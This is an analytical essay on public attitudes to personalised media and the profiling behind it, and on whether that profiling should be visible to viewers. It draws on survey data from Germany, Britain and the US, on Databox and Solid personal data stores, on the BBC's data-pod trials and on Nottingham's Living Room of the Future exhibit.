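*Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of services and data. In autumn 2019, a polling company surveyed 1,065 people in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States for the study. It used quotas to make the online samples resemble each country's population aged 18 to 65 in age, gender and education. Respondents rated three lists of items on a four-point scale from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable": personalised services, personal information such as age or political views, and data that services record, such as location history.

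The table gives the percentage of people who found each item somewhat or very acceptable. Where the paper reports only the percentage who objected, the figure is 100 minus that percentage.

| | Item | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Film and music recommendations | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Service | Shopping recommendations | 77 | 82 | 89 |
| Service | Search results | 63 | 60 | 71 |
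| Service | Front pages of online newspapers | 48 | 46 | 60 |
| Service | News feeds on social media | 43 | 49 | 62 |
| Service | Political advertising | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Data | Videos watched | 44 | 52 | 62 |
| Data | Purchases | 44 | 47 | 51 |
| Data | Browsing and search history | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| Data | Location history | 31 | 43 | 45 |
| Data | Whom they communicate with, and how often | 23 | 34 | 40 |

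Large majorities in Germany, Britain and the United States accepted personalised entertainment and shopping. Clear majorities in Germany and Britain objected to personalised political campaigning, while Americans were almost evenly split. Most Americans accepted personalised news, while Germans and Britons leaned against it. In Britain, 51% objected to personalised social media feeds, but this may not be a majority because the margin of error is about three percentage points.

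Acceptance also depended on the kind of personal information, and age and gender were the only kinds that most people in all three countries would let companies use. In Germany, 71% objected to the use of their political views, and the same share objected to the use of their sexual orientation, compared with 59% and 62% in Britain and about half for each in the United States. Majorities in all three countries objected to the use of household income. The aggregator that enriched Vizio's viewing data supplied age and sex, which most people accept, along with income, which most objected to.

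Americans accepted far more than Germans or Britons, but general concern about privacy doesn't explain the difference, since 82% of Americans, 82% of Germans and 81% of Britons were somewhat or very concerned. Kozyreva and colleagues also found similar attitudes to services, information and data among respondents who placed themselves at different points on a seven-point left-right scale, even in the United States. Age mattered more than politics, with acceptance mostly falling as people got older. Samples that stop at 65 may therefore overstate acceptance among television's older viewers.

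### Measuring the acceptability gap

The table shows that in Germany, 77% accepted film and music recommendations but only 44% accepted services recording the videos people watched, which is the main data a film recommender uses. Kozyreva and her co-authors use the term *acceptability gap* for the difference between how acceptable people find personalised services and how acceptable they find the data use behind them.

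To calculate it for each person, they turned the ratings into numbers in equal steps from 0 ("not acceptable at all") to 1 ("very acceptable"), so "not very acceptable" became 0.33 and "somewhat acceptable" 0.67. They then averaged each list and compared the average for services with the averages for information and for data.

Suppose a respondent called Ana rates four items on each list, although the real lists were longer.

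| List | Ana's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Films 1, shopping 0.67, search 0.67, political advertising 0 | 0.58 |
| Information | Age 0.67, gender 0.67, income 0, political views 0 | 0.33 |
| Data | Videos watched 0.67, purchases 0.33, location 0, content of messages 0 | 0.25 |

Her gap is 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25 for information and 0.58 − 0.25 = 0.33 for data. Both are positive, so she has both gaps. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents had both, 84% to 89% had at least one, and 13% to 16% had neither.

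These percentages include everyone whose average rating for services was higher, however slightly, so the typical size of the gap is more informative. The median rating for services exceeded the medians for information and data by about a quarter of the scale in Germany and a fifth in Britain. In the United States, the difference was a sixth for information and a fifth for data. Neighbouring answers are a third of the scale apart, so the typical gap was somewhat less than one step.

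The averages can also produce a gap for someone whose views don't conflict. If Ana had rated the recording of videos "very acceptable", she would fully accept both film recommendations and the data behind them. But her data average would rise only to 0.33, and she would still have a gap of 0.25, because she objects to companies using her location and reading her messages, which aren't needed for film recommendations.

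### Wanting the service without the data

People can seem inconsistent when they want personalised services without the data use that makes them possible. Kozyreva and colleagues consider two explanations. People may value both privacy and personalisation but have no common measure for weighing them, or they may not realise how much personalised services depend on data. They support the second explanation with a finding that 74% of Americans didn't know that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits.

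The wording of their survey suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. They asked respondents how acceptable it was for websites to "collect and use data about you and your past online activities" to personalise each service. Respondents who approved of film recommendations had therefore just read that these involved data about them.

The wording suggests another explanation. The services questions named a benefit, such as a film recommendation. The information questions concerned personalised advertising, and the data questions gave no purpose. Contextual integrity would predict lower ratings for data under these conditions, even from perfectly consistent people. Nissenbaum reports that when researchers leave parameters out of a description, people fill in the blanks differently. Someone who reads "location history" with no stated recipient or purpose may well imagine a bad one.

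Many people with a gap may want the same service with less data, which is often reasonable. Kozyreva and colleagues cite technical research in which recommenders used less data without performing worse. The prediction that Dev would like a crime drama used only his viewing figures and those of three other people, so he could consistently accept the recommendation and object to his address, income and home value being bought from a data broker.

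Some respondents want things that are harder to combine. If 77% of Germans accept film and music recommendations and 56% reject the recording of videos watched, at least 33% must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 133%. The same calculation gives at least 32% in Britain and 26% in the United States. A recommender could satisfy these people only if it didn't learn from their viewing. It could ask them to tick their favourite genres instead, though its suggestions would probably be cruder. To find out what they want, researchers would have to let them choose between the two versions, show them the recommendations each would produce, and ask about a data recipient and terms that everyone understands in the same way.

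### How views moved as people learned more

Most survey respondents know little about how profiling works. For Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020), researchers spent two days with 147 people in seven places across Britain and watched their opinions develop. "Online targeting" covered both personalised advertising and recommendations. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government, commissioned the study with Sciencewise, a public engagement programme.

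The researchers asked groups of participants to design an online service, such as a video platform or a shop, before telling them anything about targeting. Every group included some personalisation. Most participants already knew that adverts were based on their browsing, and many were fairly positive about this, partly because targeted offers had saved them money.

The researchers then gave a basic presentation, played videos of experts and showed how one platform recommended different content to two different profiles. Nearly everyone was shocked by the scale and sophistication of targeting, including those who considered themselves well informed. Some had overestimated the data collection, believing that their phones listened to them, but had underestimated how much companies could infer from ordinary browsing. They were most troubled by inferences about their personality, mood or mental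 health, which they felt they had never agreed to share. They were much less worried about details they had knowingly given, such as age or gender, provided the company didn't pass them on.

Between the two sessions, participants tried to change their own settings. Most found the controls hard to find and use, and several suspected that companies had done this on purpose. One participant removed football from a list of interests, kept cricket, and still saw repetitive sports ads.

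Most participants were more concerned by the end than at the start, but the majority still saw real value in targeting and were unsure whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Two smaller groups of similar size were sure, one that the benefits were greater and the other that they weren't. Almost everyone wanted some change. Participants' worries had also spread beyond privacy to the effects of targeting on vulnerable people and to extreme or misleading content. Six participants said close relatives had drifted towards extreme views about anorexia or conspiracy theories, and partly blamed recommendations.

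Some participants would even accept more data processing for a purpose they approved of. In certain circumstances, and with enough oversight, they were willing to let platforms assess all users to find vulnerable ones, especially children. Their objections were therefore not only about the amount of data collected.

The study can't show how much of the change came from the facts themselves, because it had no comparison group and participants spent two days with moderators who prompted them to discuss possible harms. Ipsos MORI also warns readers to treat proportions from the workshops as indicative. Still, most participants worried more as they came to understand targeting better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people object only because they don't understand it.

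A follow-up online survey of about 2,200 British adults found that acceptance depended heavily on who targeted the adverts. 72% found targeted adverts acceptable in government awareness campaigns, while 60% found them unacceptable when political parties used them to persuade voters, and 77% found them unacceptable when gambling companies used them to reach people who like to bet. Purpose seemed to matter too. When public bodies used detailed analysis of people's online activity, 45% objected to reminders to pay council tax and 24% objected to advice about flu jabs. The sender may account for part of that difference, because the National Health Service is more trusted than local government.

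Ipsos MORI and Kozyreva's team surveyed Britain within about three months of each other and got nearly the same result on political advertising, with 60% and 61% against. Their results on entertainment differed more: 68% of Ipsos MORI's respondents accepted a music app that played what they were likely to enjoy, while 84% of Kozyreva's accepted film and music recommendations. The questions and age ranges also differed. Acceptance was much higher for entertainment than for politics in both surveys, and that ranking is more reliable than either figure for entertainment.

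### Newer surveys on news, entertainment and AI

In 2025, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people in 27 markets how comfortable they were with websites and apps that select content for them automatically. They were most comfortable with this for weather, at 63%, according to the institute's *Our podcast*. Majorities were also comfortable with it for music and online television, but only about half were for news.

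Kozyreva and colleagues found the same order six years earlier, with entertainment ahead of news. The percentages don't show a trend, because the countries and questions were different. The 2025 figures measure comfort with automatic selection, not acceptance of data use.

Generative AI lets publishers tailor the form of a story to each reader, as well as choose which stories to show. Few people are eager for this. Press Gazette (2025), a trade publication for journalists, reported that the most popular option in the same year's Digital News Report was AI that summarises articles, which interested 27% of people, followed by translation at 24%. In an earlier survey, 70% of news executives planned to offer summaries and 65% planned to offer translation. Some readers worried that personalisation would make them miss important stories, and collecting less data wouldn't address that concern.

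People also had a poor opinion of AI in news generally. Across 37 markets, YouGov (2025) took the share of people who expected AI to improve news in some respect and subtracted the share who expected it to make news worse. The net score was +29 for making news cheaper to produce, −8 for transparency and −18 for trustworthiness. These answers concern AI in journalism as a whole, so they are weak evidence of whether people would accept a bulletin tailored to them by a publisher they already trust.

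Meanwhile, more people are getting their news from personalised services. The *Digital News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks had overtaken television news and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used route to news, and that AI chatbot use was growing. People may have changed their minds about personalised news, but they may also have joined these networks for friends and entertainment and come across news there.

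## Three views on whether profiling should be visible

Most people in the Ipsos MORI workshops grew more worried as they learned how online targeting works. Media services could respond by keeping profiling in the background so that it doesn't worry viewers, or by showing it to viewers and letting them change it. Computer scientists have made serious arguments for both approaches. A third group doubts that making a system visible helps people much unless someone also changes the system.

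### Technology that disappears into use

The case for keeping technology in the background goes back to *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), in which Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, argued that the most profound technologies are the ones that disappear. His main example is writing, since someone who passes a street sign takes in the name without deciding to read it. Weiser attributed this to human psychology, arguing that people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough, which frees their attention for something else. He also pointed to the electric motor. A factory once had a single engine driving dozens of machines, but by 1991 a typical car contained 22 motors, and a driver would gain nothing by trying to notice each one.

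Weiser wanted computers to go the same way. Staff at his laboratory were experimenting with badges that broadcast the wearer's identity, so that doors opened for the right people and phone calls were forwarded to wherever they were in the building. Two of his colleagues built a noticeboard that personalised its display for whoever was reading it. The reader only had to wear a badge and look at the board, without using menus or answering questions. Weiser thought such systems would relieve information overload, and he hoped that using a computer could become as refreshing as a walk in the woods.

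He was thinking mostly of offices. Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues studied homes in *Unremarkable Computing* (2002), and one of them spent a year taking part in the daily lives of five households. In one, a translator they call Lucie was working at her desk when an alarm clock rang upstairs at seven. She kept typing without reacting. A little later she went to the foot of the stairs and called her children. She had evidently heard the alarm and used it, but it hadn't interrupted her. The researchers conclude that something can be audible and still be "practically invisible in use".

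Tolmie and colleagues warn that a system could be highly disruptive if it made people stop and describe a routine while they were in the middle of it. For example, two neighbours in the study walked to school together to collect their children. Whichever of them left first knocked on the other's door and walked on without waiting for an answer, although they had never discussed this arrangement.

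A television that reported all its profiling would be far worse. If a Samsung set showed just one notice for each upload, it would show about sixty an hour, too many for anyone to follow a film. A single notice at the start of the evening would be bearable, but viewers would soon learn to dismiss it. *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things* (Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, 2018) cites extensive research showing that people agree to privacy policies without reading them. People turn on a television to watch something, and on most evenings they have no new decision to make about profiling.

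This is a good argument against constant notices, but a poor one for hiding the profiling altogether. Lucie can ignore the alarm because she knows what it does, and if it failed one morning she would soon find out. Dev never learned what the ACR software in his television does, so he can't have stopped noticing it in Weiser's sense. If it leads to a wrong guess that he has a small child, he may see odd adverts and never find out why.

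Tolmie and colleagues write that "the aim is not for a hidden computer". In slides for a 1994 talk, Weiser described writing as "literally visible, effectively invisible". That description fits the row of suggestions on a home screen but not encrypted traffic to a recognition server, which viewers have never seen.

Weiser also warned that hundreds of networked computers in every room, all able to sense people, could make earlier totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy", and he named marketing firms among those who might misuse the data. He proposed building in cryptography from the start. Encryption would protect Dev's viewing log from eavesdroppers, but the company that receives the log could still use it to build a profile.

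### Seeing and steering the data

Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Data Interaction*, want people to have a part in what happens to their data. They describe a loop in which software that people can't inspect draws inferences from their data, and companies or machines act on those inferences. The actions can change what people do next, which produces more data. They argue that people need legibility, agency and negotiability to take part in this loop.

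*Legibility* is how well people can understand what data a service collects, what it infers and what effect this has. Transparency is not enough, because a company could publish all its code and most customers still would not understand what it does with their data. *Agency* is the capacity to act, for instance by opting out or correcting a false inference. *Negotiability* is the ability to revisit a decision as circumstances change, and to settle it with other people the data concerns.

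Dev's television would be legible if it showed the guess about a child and the cartoons that led to it. He would have agency if he could delete the guess or exclude the cartoons. Negotiability would let him keep the guess while a grandson was staying and remove it afterwards, and would also give anyone else who used the television a say.

Few people would want to do this every evening, and Mortier and colleagues don't expect them to. They think many people will want to look occasionally, out of curiosity or because something has gone wrong, and should be able to when they do. They suggest, among other things, a periodic "data statement" listing who has accessed a person's data and how they have used it. This could be sent monthly, without interrupting a film. Mortier and colleagues end the paper by endorsing "calm technology", a later idea of Weiser's, so the two positions are closer than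 they first appear. Both allow people to ignore a system most of the time, but Mortier and colleagues insist that people should still be able to predict what it will do.

They also argue that companies could benefit. They cite a 2012 survey of 1,464 British consumers, in which 65% said they would share more data with organisations that were open about its use and let them give or withdraw permission. The question combined openness with control, so it is unclear whether respondents wanted openness, control or both.

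### Moving the computation to the data

Normally a streaming service copies Dev's viewing history to its own servers and runs its calculations there. Haddadi, Howard and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Personal Data* that someone like Dev instead keep his data on a Databox, a personal system that would include a small computer at home. Companies would send their software to it.

*Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2018) sets out the steps a company follows to use someone's data. The company writes an app and puts it in the Databox app store with a manifest that lists the data the app needs and what it will do with them. A recommender's manifest might list 90 days of Dev's viewing history, to be used to rank tonight's programmes. Dev authorises this when he installs the app, and the box then enforces the limits on what the app can read. The app ranks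 the programmes on the box, which logs all the processing. Dev can read the log, and under the 2015 proposal an outside auditor potentially could too.

Most personal data stores do less than this. The Digital Futures Commission's *Education Data Futures* (2022) distinguishes "data vaults", which store data, from systems like Databox that also process it. One such vault is Solid, developed by Tim Berners-Lee. Each person has a "pod", and apps need permission to read from it. However, *A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (2023) points out that Solid can't control what happens to the data once an app has read it.

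| | Ordinary streaming service | Solid pod | Databox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Dev's history is kept | The company's servers | Dev's pod | Dev's box |
| What the company receives | The full history | Whatever Dev lets it read | Results, if Dev permits |
| What happens if Dev changes his mind | He has to ask the company to delete its copy | The company can read nothing new but may keep copies | The app loses access, and the company may keep earlier results |

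The difference matters most to a resigned viewer. With a Databox, he has to rely less on a company's promise to delete his data, because the company never received the raw data.

But a company may not need the raw data. An app could send out a single result, "small child at home: 0.88", and Dev might object to exactly that. Recommendations also need other people's histories, and if everyone used a Databox, those of Ana, Ben and Chloe would be stored in three other homes.

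Haddadi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to build such systems had not really succeeded, and that a box holding all of its owner's data could contain more information about that person than Amazon or Google has. When one of the researchers tried to gather their own digital records, the incomplete collection came to more than 55 gigabytes, some of it over ten years old.

In a shared room, personalised media can reveal one person's data to everyone else. Colley and Crabtree's *Object Based Media, the IoT and Databox* describes a plan for an exhibition called the Living Room of the Future, where a Databox would run programmes that adapt to data from the home. The paper imagines a programme that uses a husband's location data and reveals to his family that he goes to the pub three times a week. Showing Dev his profile on the television could cause the same problem, because anyone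 watching with him would see it too.

### The BBC's data pods

The BBC joined the Databox project in 2018 and later moved to Solid. It also built a prototype data store that let people explore records of their viewing, spending, fitness and carbon emissions, but did not yet let them control who had access. Research Live's *A private life* (2023) reports that the research company Savanta tested the idea, and that 68% of people under 35 in its survey were open to using a personal data store. Those who tried the prototype liked seeing their data in one place. The health and finance sections were the most popular, while the media section, which mattered most to the BBC, did not "land".

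The BBC then looked for a media service that people would want for its own sake, and chose the watch party, in which friends in different places watch the same programme together. It launched BBC Together + Data Pod as a public trial in October 2022. The service stored what each person had watched, and with whom, in that person's pod. According to Sharp and Thompson's *Social TV and the future of data* (2022), users could then view, edit or delete this record, or share it with the BBC for research and later withdraw permission. The BBC still received anonymous statistics on how many people used the service and how many shared their data, according to *The BBC shows its audience the future of personal data access and consent*, published by Inrupt, Berners-Lee's company, which supplied the software.

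The opening screen had three buttons, which let users continue, leave the service, or choose "I don't understand Data Pods". Users were free to withhold their records from the BBC, but they needed a pod to use this version of the watch party.

The BBC said it would publish what it learned. Eleni Sharp, who led the product, told Research Live that the trial had been a success so far, with many repeat visitors. Neither that article nor Inrupt's account reports how many people opened, changed or shared their records, and people may have come back just because they liked watching with friends. *Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores* (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BBC's data-store projects never reached full deployment.

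Sharp and Thompson also mention that much of the data management happened in the background, "invisible to users unless they look". Even a service designed to show people their data was therefore partly hidden by default, and without figures it's impossible to tell how many people looked.

In 2023, Theys and colleagues surveyed 2,335 adults in Flanders, Belgium, 826 of whom read a description of a data store that would let media services exchange people's histories and improve their recommendations. Only 38% would share their viewing history for this, 14% their location and 10% their social media connections. The researchers then built a clickable mock-up with labels showing which data the recommendations used, and controls for removing those data. Of the 17 people who tried it, all aged 18 to 44, 94% would share their viewing history, compared with 53% of survey respondents of the same ages,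 who had only read the description.

This supports Human-Data Interaction, whose principles guided the design, much less strongly than it appears to. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the 17 were better educated than the survey respondents and spent about an hour with an interviewer. The mock-up contained invented data, so nobody had to decide whether to reveal anything real. Theys and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Because the mock-up gave people an explanation and controls together, there is no way to tell which made the difference.

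### Seeing without knowing

The best-known critique of transparency is *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. They question the often unstated assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand how it works and can then hold it to account. They argue that looking at one part of a system may explain little when its behaviour depends on software, companies and users that keep changing. Understanding a system also gives people no power over a company that doesn't have to respond to them. And transparency can leave individuals to find, interpret and act on the information themselves.

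Suppose Dev's television does show him the 0.88. He can't check it, because he can't see the other viewers' answers behind it. If he deletes it, the service may work it out again next week from the same programmes. Even if it stays deleted, the advertiser still has the other households on its list, and the method that put him there hasn't changed.

Mortier and colleagues would accept some of this, since they also say that transparency isn't enough and doubt that people can manage all their own data without changes in the law. The disagreement is over how much individual controls can achieve. *Seeing without Knowing* gives reason to fear that the controls mostly create work for users, and pods are some evidence of this. People would probably have several pods from different providers, and *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) argues that this would create more copies of their data and more interactions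 with it. Using Solid also doesn't make a company compliant with European data protection law. It shifts obligations among the pod's user, its provider and app makers, according to *Assessing the Solid Protocol in Relation to Security & Privacy Obligations* (2022).

A more serious objection is that disclosure can increase trust in a practice that hasn't changed. A company might add a clear, friendly explanation of its profiling, change nothing else, and find that customers feel more comfortable and share more. The finding that 65% of British consumers would share more with open organisations could be read as evidence for this, as could the Flemish mock-up. In its account of the BBC trial, Inrupt describes permissions and consent as ways to "collect better user data", and ends by offering to help other companies strengthen customer trust.

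That doesn't make the disclosure dishonest. If a company gives people real control and they respond by sharing more, the company may have earned their trust. The charge holds only if comfort rises whatever the company discloses. Researchers could test this with two equally friendly notices, one about a harmless use of viewing data and one about a use most people reject. If both made viewers equally comfortable, the notices would be working as advertising. If only the first made them comfortable, viewers would be taking in what they read.

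Disclosure can also leave people feeling weaker. *Data Lives*, a study of a small group for the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that participants could see the dense jargon of terms and conditions as "a show of force" by the organisation rather than an agreement. Someone who reacts this way may receive all the relevant information and come away more resigned.

Visibility can still be useful. The Federal Trade Commission could not have taken Vizio to court without finding out that the company's televisions were tracking viewers. But the commission is a government agency with the power to sue. Individual viewers have much less power, so the critique applies mainly to disclosure that is aimed at individuals and offered as the only remedy.

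### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as whether people have a right to know about profiling even if knowing only upsets them, and partly about how people react to visible profiling.

It is unclear whether people become more or less comfortable when a service shows them its profiling. Tolmie and colleagues' work suggests that people will dislike being shown profiling if it interrupts what they are doing. Mortier and colleagues expect trust to grow when people can understand and influence the system. Critics of transparency think comfort might rise even if nothing has improved, so a rise wouldn't show whether they or Mortier and colleagues are right. A fall wouldn't prove that disclosure had failed, either, because people may have learned something they were right to dislike.

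It is also unclear whether information or control changes people's acceptance of profiling. To separate the two, researchers would need to give some people only an explanation, some only a working switch, some both and some neither. Mortier and colleagues treat understanding as a precondition for using controls well, so they should expect the group with both to do best. If Ananny and Crawford are right, an explanation alone should change little, and a switch should matter only if the company has to obey it.

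Finally, Human-Data Interaction depends on some people, though not everyone, acting on what they learn by adjusting their settings when it matters to them. If hardly anyone does, viewers may be content to be left alone, as defenders of unobtrusive technology could argue, or they may be resigned. Counting who used the controls can't distinguish between the two by itself.

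## The Living Room of the Future, a room that reported its data use

Researchers at the University of Nottingham asked viewers and broadcasters about television driven by personal data, then helped build a room where people could try it. Displays listed the data the room was collecting while visitors watched a film, so the researchers could ask people about data use they had just seen instead of asking them to imagine it.

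Sailaja, Crabtree and Stenton began with the programme guide, the on-screen list of what to watch. *Challenges of using Personal Data to drive Personalised Electronic Programme Guides* (2017) describes four focus groups in which 20 adults discussed mock-ups of four guides. The first guide was filled in automatically from the viewer's history. The second was an empty calendar for viewers to fill. The third kept a separate profile for each set of people who watched together, and the fourth used connected devices around the home to work out who was watching, in which room and when.

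Participants preferred personalised guides to existing ones, and they wanted the software to do most of the choosing. The calendar gave them the most control over what appeared, but one participant said it "sounds like a lot of work".

The participants did not trust the data collection, however. One wasn't prepared to give up data just for better recommendations. Another imagined landing on a watch list after viewing too many programmes about terrorism, and a third was alarmed that the system might record their children. They often distrusted companies more than the technology, and most asked for dashboards or similar displays showing what was happening to their data. One participant doubted that settings would be enough, because someone who chooses the strictest options on Facebook still has to trust Facebook to obey them.

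For *Explicating the Challenges of Providing Novel Media Experiences*, Sailaja, Crabtree and colleagues interviewed 20 employees of a large British media organisation. Sailaja's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Challenges of Using Personal Data in Media Experiences* (2019), identifies it as the BBC, which was starting to require users to sign in. Staff saw lost trust and a damaged reputation as major risks of using personal data, and one described "don't be creepy" as an informal mission. Another thought that avoiding personal data was also risky, because audiences who expected personalisation would find the BBC irrelevant. One employee wanted to make sure that the BBC served everyone, but was reluctant to ask users about their ethnicity or religion because the question itself would be creepy.

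### Inside the room

*The Living Room of the Future*, by Sailaja, Colley and colleagues, describes the room the team built next as a design fiction, a prototype that mixes real and invented technology so that people can react to a possible future. The room opened in May 2018 at FACT, an arts centre in Liverpool. The organisers extended its planned five-day run by 15 days, and more than 2,000 people came, according to *Living Room of the Future*, an entry in REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research.

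The room was about 3.5 metres square and held a sofa, a coffee table, lamps and a television. Pressure sensors in the sofa cushions detected when someone sat down. Very short-range readers in the tables, like those for contactless cards, detected when someone picked up a tagged object. The film was object-based, so software could change which clips played and in what order.

A visit lasted five to ten minutes. When the first person sat down, the blinds closed, the lights changed colour and the film began. Picking up a travel card added footage of an underground train to the film, a drinks bottle added shots of rain, and a book about a building in Sarajevo added more footage of that building. The room's devices also responded to the film, so when wind blew through a girl's hair on screen, a fan blew warm air at the sofa. Nobody explained these connections beforehand.

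All the processing ran on a Databox, the home computer that lets companies' software use personal data without taking the raw data away.

### What the displays disclosed and what they invented

The first of three disclosures came from the "data monitor", a small tablet on the coffee table that scrolled through short announcements as the film played. The thesis prints the whole script, some of which was fictional.

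| Announcement on the monitor | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| A greeting once visitors had sat down | Real: the sofa's pressure sensors |
| A promise of more about the building in the book | Real: a reader detected that someone had picked up the book |
| Notices that the fan had started or the lights had changed | Real: the room's devices, working in step with the film |
| A warning that visitors were dehydrated | Fictional |
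| A count of dust mites and the visitor's chance of respiratory illness | Fictional |
| Checks on the audience's attention and excitement | Fictional "emotional analysis" |

The second disclosure came after the film, when an ultraviolet lamp lit up fluorescent materials on the connected objects, the Databox and the paths data took between them. Visitors then watched a shorter version of the film and could pick things up again, knowing what was connected.

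Finally, a printer built into the coffee table produced a receipt. It listed when the visitors had sat down, which objects they had picked up and which of three endings the software had chosen. It also stated that the Databox had processed the data "locally and ethically", shared nothing with third parties and deleted everything.

One line on the receipt recorded whether the visitor had drunk any water. The sensors could detect only that someone had picked up the bottle, so this entry was an inference and would have been wrong for anyone who put the bottle down unopened.

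Apart from that, the room did very little real profiling. It mostly turned an event, such as a lifted travel card, into an instruction to play a clip. The announcements that looked most like profiling, about visitors' health and emotions, were fictional. Sailaja wanted visitors to believe them so that they would talk about what such a system might collect. This worked, but it complicates the visitors' praise for the monitor. One visitor, called Louise in the paper, was glad to have learned about the emotional analysis and said, "If the screen wasn't there then I would have no idea". In fact, the room wasn't analysing her emotions, and the information about dust that other visitors found useful was also invented.

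Louise could not check the announcements. Her reaction supports the worry that a disclosure can make people feel informed even when it is inaccurate.

### Delight in the gallery, reluctance at home

During the first five days, 59 adults in 30 groups of up to three agreed to take part in the study. In a questionnaire before they went in, 43 said they were concerned about data privacy, 12 said "maybe" and 3 said they weren't. Afterwards a researcher interviewed them without a fixed list of questions, using the receipt and a diagram of the data flows to get them talking.

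Nearly everything participants said about the film and the room was enthusiastic. They called it "magic" and compared it to a heartbeat, and many felt they were in the film. One man said, "I want my living room to be like that."

He seems to have been unusual, since most of the people quoted became much more hesitant when the conversation turned to living with such a system. Sailaja and colleagues identified the topics visitors raised but did not count how many people held each view, so the study doesn't show what share of the 59 would have refused to have the room at home. Tallying the quotations would not give a reliable count either, because the thesis prints what is plainly the same remark about deletion under two invented names.

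Some of the reluctance had little to do with data. One visitor would have enjoyed the effects in a cinema but said of home, "I don't need to have that level of immersion." Another described her living room as the place "where I want to go to get away from it all", and did not want it to prompt her to do things. A third liked the idea but felt it took away his autonomy, because he now changes the channel himself when he is bored, and this system might do it for him. They could object just as strongly to a room that collected no personal data and changed its lights at random.

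Others objected to where the data might go. Visitors imagined strangers learning how often they opened a bottle of wine, and one pair thought people would change their behavior at home if anyone outside could see such a record. Another visitor imagined a health insurer raising his premium because his house was dusty. His worry was about who might receive the dust reading, as contextual integrity would predict. He was also reacting to one of the fictional announcements, which shows that even an invented inference could lead people to worry about its consequences.

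A living room also has guests, who don't choose its settings. One visitor said she would dislike being recorded in a neighbour's house, where she would be a bystander and the system wouldn't need her data. Another guessed there were sensors in the cushions and thought about sitting on the floor, because "the couch suddenly became very suspicious". Groups also asked how the software would please three people who wanted different things. An individual consent screen doesn't address these problems, because the person who clicks "agree" may be the only one in the room who has seen it.

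Several visitors doubted that they would get a fair return for their data. One thought it wasn't worth giving away so much private information for "just entertainment". Another was happy to hand over data in exchange for something useful, a simple case of the privacy calculus. Some would have preferred the same technology in the kitchen, where it could turn down the stove or warn them about an ingredient they were allergic to. The type of data also mattered to one woman, who didn't mind the room recording which objects she picked up but would have minded if it had learned her passport or insurance number.

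A visitor called Tanya in the paper raised the objection that is hardest to answer with better privacy protection. She trusted broadcasting because "everyone gets the same as me". If software she couldn't inspect altered a programme for her, she might trust the programme less. Another visitor wondered whether he would get the whole story if the news were personalised. A broadcaster could keep all of Tanya's data inside her house and still lose her trust, because she objects to the personalisation itself. She might accept a recommender that suggests programmes, as long as the programmes themselves stay the same for everyone.

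### Reassurance from deletion

Visitors responded well to the Databox. One said he would quite like the system at home if he could be sure the data would only be used there or deleted. Another preferred it to giving an outside company control. Sailaja and colleagues conclude that processing data locally and then deleting it could build widespread confidence in this kind of media.

The Databox also appealed to BBC staff. Sailaja interviewed nine of them about the room, and one said it was better for the BBC not to hold the data, because then nobody could accuse it of misuse.

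But the visitors were reacting to a description of the Databox. The receipt described the processing as ethical, the interviewer explained how the box kept data in the room, and visitors then said they liked "the ethical data thing". Some of the Databox's developers also worked on the study. The nine BBC interviewees were hardly neutral either. Sailaja describes the BBC's staff as almost co-designers of the room.

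A few visitors noticed that they were relying on the researchers' word. One said he had been told that his data would be deleted but had no "way of being 100% sure". Another had no reason to think the researchers were lying but was still cautious because he didn't know how they deleted the data. A third was comfortable while the data stayed in the room but expected it would inevitably get out. That expectation is a milder version of the belief behind resignation. If many viewers share it, a broadcaster that installs a Databox will also need someone independent to verify what the box does.

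### Whether visibility helped

The monitor made people more aware of tracking. One visitor saw it respond when she picked up the travel card, and began to think about how much a real card records, including where she goes, when, and what she spends. She used such a card every day but had never thought about this before. Her companion said she would definitely want to know about the data flows if this were her own living room, partly out of curiosity and partly to make sure things weren't going too far.

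People could find the monitor unsettling and still want it. If they wanted profiling hidden for their own peace of mind, some would likely have asked for the monitor to be removed, but no one does in the published interviews.

Some visitors complained that the monitor distracted them from the film. One woman spent much of her visit trying to work out what her actions had changed instead of watching. Another found it stressful to wonder whether she had altered the story by leaning back, and said, "I just want to watch the movie". Defenders of unobtrusive technology predict this kind of distraction. For other visitors, the monitor turned the room into a game. One man "just grabbed everything" because the screen responded each time, so the disclosure led him to generate more data.

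The design caused some of the confusion. The team didn't want the room to work like a giant remote control, so picking up the book a second time had no effect. A visitor who repeated an action to test whether it affected the room would have wrongly concluded that it didn't.

Telling visitors afterwards avoided the interruption, and they learned that the room was using their data, but many still didn't understand how. One visitor read on her receipt that the software had chosen ending C and said, "That doesn't mean anything to me." Another pointed out that he hadn't seen the other endings, so for all he knew the film was the same for everyone. With a more useful receipt, visitors might have read that the train scene appeared because someone picked up the travel card, and seen a few seconds of what would have played otherwise.

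Visitors could leave objects alone, but they couldn't switch off a sensor, correct an entry on the receipt or watch the film without data collection. Several asked for controls, such as voice commands, but admitted that managing their data would take time they didn't want to spend. The focus groups had similarly liked the idea of choosing but not the calendar. The BBC interviewees wanted controls that were "apparent, but not disturbing", and some argued that automatic deletion would spare most people the work.

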